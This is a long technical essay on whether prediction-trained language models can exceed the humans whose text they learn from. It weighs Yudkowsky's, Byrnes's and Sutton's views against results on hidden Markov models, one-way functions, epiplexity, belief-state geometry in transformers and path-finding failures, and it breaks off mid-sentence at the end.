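Gradient descent can build a complicated ability in small steps if the unfinished versions are already useful, but unfinished versions of hash reversal are barely useful. SHA-256, a common hash function, scrambles its input in 64 rounds, and a mistake in an early round spreads through all the later ones. A network that got only that early round wrong would produce output as useless as random digits, so its predictions of the passwords wouldn't improve. Even a network that computed the function perfectly would gain almost nothing at first, because testing a thousand of the 209 billion possible passwords would reduce its loss by an average of only 0.0000002 bits per pair.

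Training therefore has no gradual path to this ability, no matter how much the complete ability would lower the loss. The problem is milder for products of small primes, because a model that had learned only to test for divisibility by 3 would already predict some of the lines better.

Yudkowsky's side can answer that ordinary text has many hidden causes that a model can learn about gradually, predicting better with each step. Consider the confused patients with tremors again, and suppose, with made-up figures, that half of them have high ammonia. A model with no other information has an average loss of 1 bit on the result. Suppose also that half of the patients have liver disease, and that the result is high for 80% of those patients and 20% of the others. A model that learns to use this fact lowers its average loss to 0.72 bits, and learning about a relevant drug or infection can lower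 it further. Each piece of knowledge improves prediction before the model learns the next, so gradual training can accumulate them, and this process isn't limited to what the doctors knew.

It is uncertain how widely this applies. Some scientific ideas might predict no better than a rule of thumb until several of their parts are in place. Those ideas would be more like the hash than the liver disease.

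Human text can also give a model partial credit on problems where it would otherwise get none. Byrnes gave the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time would solve it once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it would practically never get credit if only a correct final answer counted. If people have written out solutions to similar problems, a model that predicts those solutions gets credit for each step separately. Written methods are therefore much easier to learn than unwritten methods of the same difficulty. This is probably the best reason to expect a model's abilities to cluster around human ones, even though other abilities would also lower its loss.

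### Byrnes, Sutton and Karpathy

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes wrote that when a language model produces part of a skilful plan, the explanation is 99% that humans would produce the same thing in similar circumstances. He supported this with a partly invented example in which a model has to prove something difficult. Its chance of success is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after all the post-training. Pretraining therefore accounts for 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or about 95%. In the 2026 post he compared reinforcement learning to an elephant in the room and imitative learning to Mount Everest.

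These figures don't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky. Byrnes uses "imitative learning" to mean pretraining and later training on chosen examples, so anything a model discovers to predict text better counts as imitation. The 156 bits also include learning to write English and mathematical notation, which everyone agrees comes from the text. Byrnes said in the comments that following the human distribution of outputs means the same thing as having low perplexity. He also allowed that a model might compute those outputs differently from a person, and a defender of Yudkowsky could accept all of these points.

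Byrnes acknowledged in 2025 that models sometimes generalise in ways people wouldn't, for instance when a strange prompt gets around their safety training. He also noted that the training text includes fiction and data dumps, which are poor records of how people behave. His view includes a prediction that is easier to test, which is that to the extent that models rely on imitative learning, he expects them to be competent mainly in subjects where there are human data and concepts to learn from.

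Richard Sutton, who received the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a stronger claim. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that large language models are "about mimicking people". He argued that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and he doubted that they have a model of the world. Patel objected that next-token prediction means predicting what comes next and learning from the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, so it is an action, not the world's response to one. He added that a model in use doesn't change when something unexpected happens.

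Sutton is right that an ordinary deployed model has fixed parameters. But his distinction between what people say and what happens doesn't work for text that records events. If a report says a patient's ammonia was normal, predicting the doctor's next word and predicting the laboratory's finding are the same task. His distinction is more convincing for opinions and small talk.

He was more appreciative in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), where he called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language. He estimated that language use makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint there was that the internet is finite and the world is massively bigger than everything people have stored on it, so he expects human text eventually to hold these systems back. That could be true even if a model learned far more from the text than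 any of its writers knew.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also described pretraining as imitation of humans. The programmer Simon Willison quoted him in October 2025 as saying that this process builds "ghosts or spirits" and not animals. Karpathy agrees with the critics about how models learn, but his conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's claim about minds.

The critics also disagree with one another. Sutton says that mimicking people isn't building a model of the world, whereas Byrnes says that imitative learning gives a model a huge body of interconnected knowledge. Kulveit thinks brains and GPTs do the same task in the abstract, because both predict their input, but Byrnes considers them profoundly different. In pretraining, if the next letter is "a", the network becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. A person who sees someone skateboarding learns something about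 skateboarding, but may take it up or avoid it depending on whether they admire or despise the skater.

Sutton goes further and denies that imitation is a basic way of learning for any animal, since nobody can show an infant which muscles to move. Patel brought up Arctic hunters, who have to copy their elders because no one could reason out every step of catching a seal and making it safe to eat. Sutton accepted the example but called it a small addition to learning by trial and error. If he and Byrnes are right about brains, a model that reproduces human methods still learned them differently from how people do.

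### The questions that divide the two sides

Both sides accept the claim about the task, so more examples of texts that are hard to predict won't move either of them. Four questions remain:

1. Is predicting a process harder than producing it in general, or mainly in special cases such as hashes? If the gap is confined to one-way functions, the critics can treat it as a curiosity.
2. Does real training find the hidden causes behind the text? The loss budget suggests that it will find the cheap ones, but it doesn't tell us which causes are cheap.
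3. Do models outperform the people whose text they learned from, and if so, did the advantage come from pretraining?
4. Does a trained predictor work like a human mind? Yudkowsky would be surprised if it did. Kulveit expects human-like thinking in some places and very different methods in others, depending on the limits the model is under.

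## Whether predicting a process is harder than producing it

Predicting a process can't be much easier than producing it, because a system that gives the correct probability for every next symbol can also produce the process by sampling from those probabilities one symbol at a time. Apart from the random draws, a producer therefore needs no more memory or computing time than a predictor. This doesn't settle how much more a predictor might need. Researchers have compared the two tasks by memory and by computing time, with quite different results.

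### A frog and a notebook

Suppose a frog is always either resting or ready, and every minute a naturalist writes down "silence" or "croak". A resting frog stays silent for the minute and has a 50% chance of becoming ready by the end of it. A ready frog has a 50% chance of croaking each minute. If it croaks, it goes back to resting. Otherwise, it stays ready.

This is a hidden Markov model, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a next state (possibly the same one), with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states are hidden because the notebook contains only the symbols. A program that produces such notebooks only needs to remember which of the two conditions the frog is in and toss a coin each minute.

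A reader predicting the next entry can't see the frog, so the best they can do is keep a belief state, which here is the probability that the frog is ready. After a croak the frog is resting, so this probability is 0 and the next entry has to be "silence". After that silence the probability that the frog is ready is 1/2, and the chance of a croak in the following minute is 1/4.

Now suppose the reader sees a second silence. Four equally likely things could have happened in that minute: the frog was resting and stayed that way, it was resting and became ready, it was ready and kept quiet, or it was ready and croaked. The silence rules out the croak, and two of the remaining three leave the frog ready, so the reader's belief that the frog is ready rises to 2/3. In general, a belief of b becomes 1/(2 − b) after a silence and 0 after a croak.

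A similar update works for any hidden Markov model. Write b(i) for the belief that the machine is in state i, and T(i, x, j) for the probability that a machine in state i emits the symbol x and moves to state j. After x appears, the new belief in state j is

new b(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, x, j) / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) T(i, x, k)

This is Bayes' theorem. The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of emitting x and ending in state j, and the denominator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of emitting x. The denominator is also the probability that the predictor should have given to x beforehand, so the predictor can use the same sums to predict and to update.

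As the silences continue, the reader's belief goes through 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, without repeating. Each value gives a different chance of a croak, so a perfect predictor of this two-state frog needs infinitely many states.

Venegas-Li and Crutchfield (2023), in *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes*, call a process irreducibly nonunifilar if a hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate it but none can predict it. They studied sequences of quantum measurements, but the definition also applies to the frog. Prediction is difficult because a silent minute can leave a resting frog in either condition. If the current state and the emitted symbol always fixed the next state, a reader who once knew the frog's condition would never lose track of it.

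The frog is a mild case because each croak reveals its condition, so the predictor only has to count the silences since the last croak. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (Brodu and Crutchfield, 2021) states that processes from generators of this kind typically need uncountably many predictive states. A count is not enough to predict those processes, so the predictor has to keep track of the probabilities themselves.

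Predicting the frog perfectly takes infinitely many states, but nearly all of them barely improve the prediction. A quarter of the entries in a long notebook are croaks, so a predictor with no memory has an average loss of 0.811 bits per entry. Remembering only whether the last entry was a croak reduces the loss to 0.689. With four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more silences since the last croak, the loss is 0.6784. The perfect predictor, which never stops counting, reaches 0.6779. All the states beyond the fourth together reduce the loss by about 0.0006 bits per entry.

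### The perturbed coin

Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) compared predicting and generating exactly for a simpler kind of process in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*. They imagined a mouse that has to generate an escape path and a fox that has to predict it, and asked whether some paths are easier to generate than to predict. One of their examples is the perturbed coin, a sequence of heads and tails in which each toss differs from the one before with probability p. If p is 0.45, each toss has a 55% chance of matching the one before.

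A predictor can treat two pasts as the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows. For the perturbed coin this leaves two states, one for pasts that end in heads and one for pasts that end in tails. They are equally common, so the predictor's state holds 1 bit of information, even if p is 0.499. The amount drops to zero only when p is exactly 0.5, because the last toss then no longer matters.

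A generator can get by with less. Ruebeck and colleagues describe an earlier three-state machine, the Löhr model, whose states amount to "print heads", "print tails" and "toss a fair coin". At p = 0.45 the machine decides after each toss what to do next: 10% of the time it will repeat the last result, and 90% of the time it will toss the fair coin. The coin also repeats the last result half the time, so the total chance of a repeat is 10% + 45% = 55%, as it should be. The machine is in "print heads" 5% of the time, in "print tails" 5% of the time, and in "toss a fair coin" the other 90%, when it has no need to remember the last toss. The average information in its state is

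2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.57 bits

The predictor can't do the same, because it can't see which state the machine is in. After heads, there is a 10% probability that the machine is in "print heads" and a 90% probability that it is in "toss a fair coin". After tails, the 10% applies to "print tails" instead, so the predictor has to remember whether it saw heads or tails.

Ruebeck and colleagues found that a two-state generator is always smaller than the Löhr model. At p = 0.45, their formulas give a machine that tosses a coin landing heads 55% of the time in one state and always prints tails in the other. It uses the biased coin after any heads, and after any tails it goes to the always-tails state with probability 2/11 and otherwise uses the biased coin. It is in the biased-coin state 10/11 of the time, so its state holds only about 0.44 bits.

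These fractions of a bit are averages over many copies. The states of 1,000 independent generators would compress to about 440 bits, while those of 1,000 predictors would need 1,000 bits. A single two-state generator still needs a switch with two positions, as the predictor does, and the Löhr model needs three positions.

The predictor also gets very little for its memory. A predictor that ignored the last toss would lose 1 bit per toss, and the best predictor loses 0.993. It therefore stores a whole bit in order to save 0.007 bits per toss. The same calculation for other values of p gives:

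| Chance that a toss differs from the last | Best predictor's memory (bits) | Smallest generator's memory (bits) | Loss saved per toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.029 |
| 45% | 1 | 0.44 | 0.0072 |
| 49.9% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.000003 |

The predictor's and generator's memory needs differ most where there is almost nothing to predict. At 10%, the benefit of the predictor's memory more than justifies its use, but the generator needs nearly as much. This fits Kulveit's argument that a limited model will put its capacity where it gains most. A model with a spare bit of memory would gain more from using it on nearly anything other than a coin with p = 0.499. But this is one family of very simple processes, and the pattern needn't hold elsewhere. When the obstacle is computing time rather than memory, a perfect prediction can be very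 valuable.

### Sampling and evaluating

Updating the probabilities of a machine's N hidden states after an observation takes at most about N² multiplications, which is trivial when N is small. But the number of hidden states can grow very quickly. If a doctor's note depends on which of 40 medical conditions a patient has, there are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and each is a separate hidden state. A program can write an invented note by choosing one combination at random and then choosing findings that those conditions might cause. To calculate the probability of a particular note, it has to consider every combination that could have led to it.

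The first task is sampling from a distribution, and the second is evaluating it. With z for the hidden combination and x for the text, the probability of the text is

P(x) = Σ_z P(z) P(x | z)

To generate text, a sampler draws one value of the hidden variables z behind the text, then draws one text x given that z. Computing the probability of x requires summing over every possible z. Next-token prediction requires these sums because the probability of the next token is the probability of the text so far with that token added, divided by the probability of the text so far, and both probabilities are sums over every z.

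In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this extra work should arise in any generative model trained to maximise the probability of the data, not only in those that predict text one token at a time. Their example is a variational autoencoder, which has one network that turns hidden variables into data and another that estimates the hidden variables behind a given piece of data. Training uses both networks, but only the first is needed to generate samples. A GAN has no network for estimating hidden variables, since its training never uses P(x).

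A sum with many terms can still be easy to compute. If the 40 conditions occur independently and each affects only its own finding, the sum over a trillion combinations breaks up into 40 sums of two terms each, or 80 terms in all. Belief updating is a similar shortcut. Venegas-Li and Crutchfield point out that the number of hidden histories that fit a sequence of symbols can grow exponentially with its length, but the predictor can add together the probabilities of all the histories that end in the same state. The sum becomes difficult to compute when many hidden facts jointly affect the same words and nobody has found a way to separate them.

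### One-way functions and the order of the data

Cryptographers rely on functions for which they believe there is no shortcut. Suppose that f is a function of strings of n bits. It is one-way if it meets two conditions:

- A program can compute f in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- Any polynomial-time program that receives f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Negligible means that as n grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction.

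The definition Finzi and colleagues use also allows the attacker advice of limited length for each value of n. Because the input is random, a function that is hard to reverse only in a few rare cases doesn't qualify. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although much of modern cryptography depends on them.

Without a limit on computing time, the order of the data makes no difference to the total loss. For any two quantities X and Y, Shannon's theory of information gives

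H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

where H is the entropy and the bar means "given". Let X be a random string of n bits, and let Y be f(X), where f is a one-way permutation: a one-way function that turns every n-bit string into a different n-bit string. As with Yudkowsky's passwords and hashes, a perfect predictor loses the same total, here n bits, in either order.

Theorem 13 of *From Entropy to Epiplexity* covers predictors that have to work in polynomial time, and for these the order does matter. If one-way permutations exist, then for every constant c, once n is large enough,

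loss with Y first > loss with X first + c log₂ n

Y is as random as X, so the predictor loses about n bits on whichever comes first. If X comes first, the predictor computes Y from it and loses almost nothing on Y. If Y comes first, the predictor has to assign some probability to the correct X, with average φ. An attacker could then draw a single sample from the predictor and would invert f with probability φ. Since f is one-way, φ must be smaller than 1/nᶜ. The average loss on X is at least log₂(1/φ), so it is more than c log₂ n bits.

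The gap guaranteed by the theorem is smaller than the hash example suggests. For strings of 1,000 bits, log₂ n is about 10, so even with c = 3 the gap is only 30 bits, while most cryptographers would expect one of nearly 1,000. The gap is also only guaranteed to exceed c log₂ n once n is large enough, so the theorem guarantees nothing at any particular length. The bound is weak because the definition of a one-way function excludes success rates such as 1/n³ but allows others that are only slightly smaller. Under a stronger assumption, such as that no fast attack succeeds more often than 2^(−n/2), the same proof gives a gap of about n/2 bits.

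Finzi and colleagues also consider models that can predict the pair in either order. By Bayes' theorem, P(X) × P(Y | X) should equal P(Y) × P(X | Y). They prove that if a polynomial-time model predicts the easy direction well, its values for these two products must differ for at least one string, by a factor that eventually exceeds any power of n. A model could therefore accurately represent how somebody made a text and still be unable to infer what caused the text from reading it.

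The order in which a sequence is predicted can affect the form of the predictor even without a time limit. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, note that a stationary process, whose statistics don't change over time, has the same entropy per symbol in both directions. But the best model for predicting it forwards generally differs from the best model for predicting it backwards.

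### How complicated the predictor has to be

Theorem 13 is about how much of the data stays unpredictable. We can learn little from it about how complicated the predictor is, which matters if we want to know whether a predictor could contain methods that its generator lacks. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of the predictor's complexity called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

They start from all the programs that can both sample from a distribution and evaluate it within a time limit. For each program, they add its length in bits to its average loss on the data:

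|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program P, and E is the average over the data X. The program with the lowest total counts as the best predictor within that time limit. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and its average loss is the time-bounded entropy in Theorem 13. Length adds to the total, so each extra bit of code has to save at least one bit of loss. X is usually a whole dataset, so a pattern that occurs a million times can justify a lot of code.

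Data can be very hard to predict and still have almost no epiplexity. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that no polynomial-time program can tell apart from true randomness. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. A predictor with unlimited time could test every seed against the output, so its total loss would be only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time predictor's loss is nearly the full length of the output, while the epiplexity stays almost constant. The best such a predictor can do is give each bit a probability of 1/2, which takes a very short program. The encrypted game of rock paper scissors is also hard to predict and has little epiplexity.

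Epiplexity is high when a limited predictor can find shortcuts but needs a lot of code to describe them. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. This simple rule produces recognisable moving patterns such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

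In the Game of Life, a program can find where a glider will be after 4,000 steps by applying the rule 4,000 times to the whole grid. A program with less time can recognise the glider and move it 1,000 squares diagonally, provided nothing gets in its way. But the faster program also needs information about the other common patterns and what happens when they collide, so it is longer, and none of that information appears in the rule that generated the data. With enough computing time, the best predictor could do without this information and become simpler again. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life behaves this way under their formal definition, and they say a proof would probably be difficult.

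With unlimited time, a predictor's program never has to be much longer than the generator's. It can run the generator on every possible input and keep the inputs whose outputs match the text, which takes only a few more lines of code. A time limit rules out that search. Finzi and colleagues say "it seems likely" that, with a time limit, there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the generator, even when the predictor gets more time than the generator had. They reason that there is probably no general way to reverse processes efficiently, so different processes may need different tricks, each of which adds code.

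This is a conjecture. They have proved only that if one-way functions exist, there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. They describe this as a very modest amount of structure. The proof also doesn't show that the predictor has to be longer than the generator, because the generator that produces the data has its own secret key, which may be long.

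### From small machines to human text

Predicting a process can require more resources than generating it. The perturbed coin shows this for memory without any unproven assumption. For computing time, the claim depends on the existence of one-way functions, which few cryptographers doubt.

The gap in memory between predicting a process and producing it seems to be common, so the critics would find it hard to dismiss as a curiosity. Venegas-Li and Crutchfield proved that for almost all quantum sources of the kind they studied, and almost all of the standard measurements, an observer can't follow the resulting generator's state from its symbols. They add that this almost always rules out a finite predictor. But a common gap may not matter much, as the frog's four-state predictor shows. The cases where a perfect predictor would save many bits over any easily computed approximation are mostly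 cryptographic, and people rarely write such texts.

The memory results also compare the predictor with the smallest possible generator, and a human writer is far from the smallest. Suppose a student writes down a sequence of heads and tails that happens to follow the perturbed coin. The predictor needs about twice as much memory as the smallest machine that could have written the sequence, but that is only 1 bit, far less than the student has. Showing that a text takes more than human ability to predict requires comparing the predictor with people, and the hash example easily passes that test.

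The process that produces ordinary text also includes much more than the writer. To predict the ammonia level in a medical report, a predictor has to infer facts about the patient's physiology as well as the doctor's habits. It is unclear which of the examples this most resembles. If the symptoms can mostly be predicted separately, as in the version with one finding per condition, good prediction takes little computation. If they depend on the conditions in complicated combinations, a predictor may need a large stock of medical shortcuts that no doctor has written down, much as the fast program needs its catalogue of gliders. Some of the dependence may be so complicated that it looks random to any feasible predictor. Real notes probably include all three cases, in proportions that the theorems don't determine.

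Finzi and colleagues suggest that the limits on neural networks may be much tighter than polynomial time. It might matter whether a calculation takes quadratic or cubic time, or whether a model has a fixed number of steps or can take more by writing out its reasoning. If so, the time and tools that writers have, such as an accountant's spreadsheet, could make some ordinary text too hard for a network to predict, even when no cryptography is involved. Training wouldn't solve this, because a calculation that doesn't fit into the network's passes can't lower its loss.

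The theorems also describe the best program within some limit, and gradient descent may not find it. The ideal predictor for the frog is a single line of arithmetic, 1/(2 − b), but a network trained on the notebook would have to learn something equivalent from the croaks and silences alone, because the notebook doesn't record whether the frog is resting or ready.

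## Whether training finds the hidden causes behind the text

Researchers have run experiments much like training a network on the frog's notebook. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. They then looked for belief states inside the networks, which had received only the symbols each process emitted, not its hidden states.

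### Belief states in small networks

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. A belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. A point in a corner means certainty about one hidden state, and a point in the centre means all three are equally likely. Each new letter moves the point. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at smaller and smaller scales.

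A transformer computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each position in a sequence, and every layer updates that list. In this network, each list had 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that came closest to the three correct probabilities. When plotted, the sums closely matched the predicted fractal.

A regression with so many inputs can find patterns that aren't there, so they ran several checks. Fitting the regression on 20% of the data and testing it on the other 80% gave similar errors. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each list of activations was paired with the wrong one, the regression put every point in the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell.

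In Mess3, the probabilities of the next letter are enough to work out the belief state, so the network might represent only those probabilities. In the second process, Random-Random-XOR, the next-bit probabilities are not enough. This process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then it starts again. Once a predictor has identified the start of a group of three, the first bit doesn't help it predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the predictor has to retain the first bit to get the third one right.

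This process has 36 distinct belief states. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart each pair was in the network's activations and compared this with how far apart the beliefs were. The R², the share of the variation in one set of distances that the other accounts for, was 0.95. When they compared the activation distances with the distances between next-bit probabilities, it was only 0.31. So the network kept information that doesn't help predict the next bit but does help predict later ones.

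The network could have predicted the process without representing beliefs in this simple way. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set parameters that predicts the same process perfectly, although linear regression can't recover the beliefs from it. Gradient descent therefore stored the belief states in this form even though prediction didn't require it. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and the experiments didn't test whether the networks used the belief states to make their predictions.

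### Larger models and ordinary text

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran that test on six openly available language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had invented for the study. The language models were already trained, so they had to infer each process from the letters they were given. Their predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that point, linear regression recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

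They then replaced the activations for the current belief with those for a different belief. The model's predictions shifted to match the new belief, but inserting a random belief didn't have the same effect. This is better evidence than the regression alone that the models use something like a belief state. It isn't conclusive, because changing the belief also changes the next-letter probabilities that follow from it, and those may have caused the shift.

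The high R² values also make the models look better at the task than they were. The main model in the study typically predicted about as well as a program that uses only the last three to five letters. On half of the 20 processes from two of the families, the smallest model did no better than a program that uses only the last letter. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that are fairly predictable. However, they found signs that the activations contained more useful information than the final predictions reflected.

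Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows what the correct belief state is. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a hidden cause to the text. A language model wrote documents while a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions, chosen partly because readers would struggle to spot them. The directions formed a ring. At each token, the program had a 95% chance of keeping the same direction and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter network on about 100 million tokens of this text.

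A regression on the new network's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and an ideal observer who knew exactly how the program and the writing model worked would reach 76.2%. The R² for the full belief state was 0.49. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, still reached 52% and an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the directions, and only a little from knowing how they followed one another.

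That small advantage disappeared in the part of each document before the direction first changed, as expected if the advantage came from knowing the ring. The clues were also weak. Jerpelea estimated them at 0.05 to 0.1 nats (0.07 to 0.14 bits) per token, and singling out one of eight equally likely directions takes 3 bits, so the network had to combine evidence from many tokens. This is a single small study, but it is encouraging for Yudkowsky's side because the network learned to track something in natural-looking text that no sentence mentioned.

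Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B, a Google model trained on real text, for belief states that nobody had planted. He found 13 groups of features whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test. None of the three randomly assembled groups in the results table passed, although the table's caption says that one did.

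Only one of those five groups also gave good results when Levinson altered the activations to steer the model's writing. It seemed to represent whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Its steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group. But it had a predictive advantage only near the corners of the triangle, not in the middle, where a model undecided between the options would be. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right. Even if later work confirms them, they won't show that the model learned something the writers missed, because every writer knows whether they are writing in the first person.

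### Recovering missing inputs

Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of Sutskever's detective novel example. A program uses some information to produce a result, then deletes part of that information before the network sees the text. To predict the text well, the network has to work out what is missing, which the program never had to do.

In the hard version, the program chose a random row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and applied a procedure called Rule 30 four times. Under Rule 30, each cell's new value is

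left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ, and OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. The program then printed the original row without its first h cells, followed by the final row. If four cells are missing, there are 16 possible starting rows. A predictor can run the rule on all 16 and discard each candidate when it disagrees with a cell of the final row. The best possible loss on the final row is h bits, because that is how much information the program deleted.

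The network reached this loss, but the total computing it needed grew exponentially with h, as we'd expect if it had learned to test all 2ʰ candidates. With 10 missing cells there are about a thousand candidates, and with 30 about a billion. In a related experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied Rule 30 eight times without hiding anything. A network learned to predict the final row from the first as well as possible, but when it had to predict the first row from the final one, its loss stayed above the minimum. Cryptographers don't use Rule 30, but researchers believe that it is also hard to reverse.

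The easier version used sequences made from eight different symbols. A table has one row per symbol, giving the probabilities of the symbol that comes next. The program generated 512 symbols from a random table, then printed the table with h rows missing, followed by the symbols. To predict the next symbol, the network can look up the current symbol's row if it is visible, but otherwise has to estimate it from what followed the same symbol earlier in the sequence. Each symbol appears 64 times on average, so the estimates become fairly good.

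With some rows visible and others missing, the network's final loss matched that of a predictor that looks up the visible rows and estimates the missing ones. The network learned to do the lookup first and the estimation later. The program that generated the data did no estimating, so the network can't have copied that method from it. The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that training on prediction can only reproduce the methods that made the data, although estimating probabilities by counting is unremarkable by human standards.

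### What makes a process learnable

Rule 30 belongs to a family of 256 similar rules, and Finzi and colleagues compared three of them. Each network had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 applications of a rule. The network quickly learned Rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, but made no progress on Rule 30. Rule 54 produces recognisable shapes that move and collide, and the network kept improving on it when given more computing power. The three programs are almost the same length and take the same time to run, so a program's length and running time are a poor guide to what a network will learn from its output.

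A further experiment with Rule 54 compared a network that had to give the final row directly with one that could write out intermediate rows. The first appeared to learn more of the moving shapes as its computing power grew. The second did worse at first, but with enough computing power it suddenly overtook the first, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step. The first network didn't have enough computation to do that, so it had to learn more about the patterns the rule produces. Something similar may happen when a model has to predict the outcome of a long process in a single pass.

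The order of the text matters as well. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games people had played on the website Lichess. In one version, each record gave the moves and then the final position, which a predictor can compute by following the moves. In the other, the final position came first, so the predictor could use it to narrow down the moves that led there. For instance, if White's queen is missing from the final position, Black must have captured it.

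The two versions contain the same information, but with enough compute the networks found the board-first version harder to predict and learned more structure from it, as measured by epiplexity. With little compute, there was no difference. After some further training on new tasks, both kinds of network were equally good at chess puzzles, but those trained on the board-first version were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage and by how much. They had apparently learned more about positions because they had to work backwards from one. People write in this order too. News stories and the abstracts of scientific papers usually give the outcome before the events that led to it.

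Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much structure networks extract from different kinds of data using the same amount of computation. They found the most in web text, followed by chess games and then small images. Even in web text, the structure was a tiny fraction of the total information. Nearly all the rest was unpredictable to the networks, though a better predictor might have explained some of it.

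### A simple method that training misses

Some hidden causes are easy to work out, and training still fails to find them. The best-known example is a path-finding task from Bachmann and Nagarajan. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and the network has to find the one that ends at a given goal. A small version with two paths might look like this:

- **Connections, in random order:** 3→9, 5→7, 12→3, 20→4, 5→12, 7→20
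- **Task:** go from 5 to 9
- **Answer:** 5, 12, 3, 9

The easiest method is to start at the goal. Only 3 leads to 9, only 12 leads to 3, and 5 leads to 12, so the first step must be from 5 to 12. The networks Bachmann and Nagarajan trained should have been capable of this, yet on new examples they chose the right path no more often than by guessing, which with five paths meant about a fifth of the time. They included two transformers, one of them already trained on ordinary text, and one network of a different design called Mamba. All of them had learned to give the right answers for the 200,000 training examples.

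The problem is that next-token training shows the network the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. When it has to predict the 3, it can already see the 12, so it only has to find the connection that starts with 12. This shortcut works for every point except the first one after the centre. The network learns the shortcut quickly, and from then on it can learn to work backwards only from those first points.

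A network that guesses among five paths loses 2.3 bits on that choice. To do better, it has to perform several lookups in a row, starting from the goal, and a mistake in any of them usually leads to a useless answer. Learning only part of the method therefore doesn't improve its predictions, as with hashes, even though the complete method is short. Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that the networks were using the shortcut by giving them the first point of a wrong path. In nearly every case, the network followed that path to its end, regardless of the goal.

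They also found two ways to avoid the failure. When the network had to write the path backwards, each step became a single lookup, and even networks trained from scratch solved the task. Making the network predict the whole answer at once, without seeing the earlier parts, also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs. In those cases the network learned the later points first and worked back to the difficult one.

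Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected, but didn't test, that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist may decide on a backstory to resolve a conflict, but a model that reads the conflict and backstory first can predict the resolution without learning how the author planned it. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argued that such conclusions were unfounded or at least very limited. His transformers also failed on the original task, even with only nine points, but they succeeded on small graphs after minor changes that kept ordinary next-token training. In one, he randomly hid or replaced some earlier points in the answer. The network then sometimes had to follow two or three connections to predict the next point, which gave it smaller versions of the full problem to learn from.

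Frydenlund's methods worked less well as he increased the number or length of the paths. One reason may be that the task resembles parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. If you know every bit except one, you still can't do better than guess, so a partial solution doesn't help. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) concludes that once a network has perfected the shortcut, finding the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity.

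Most of the work since then has changed what the network has to predict:

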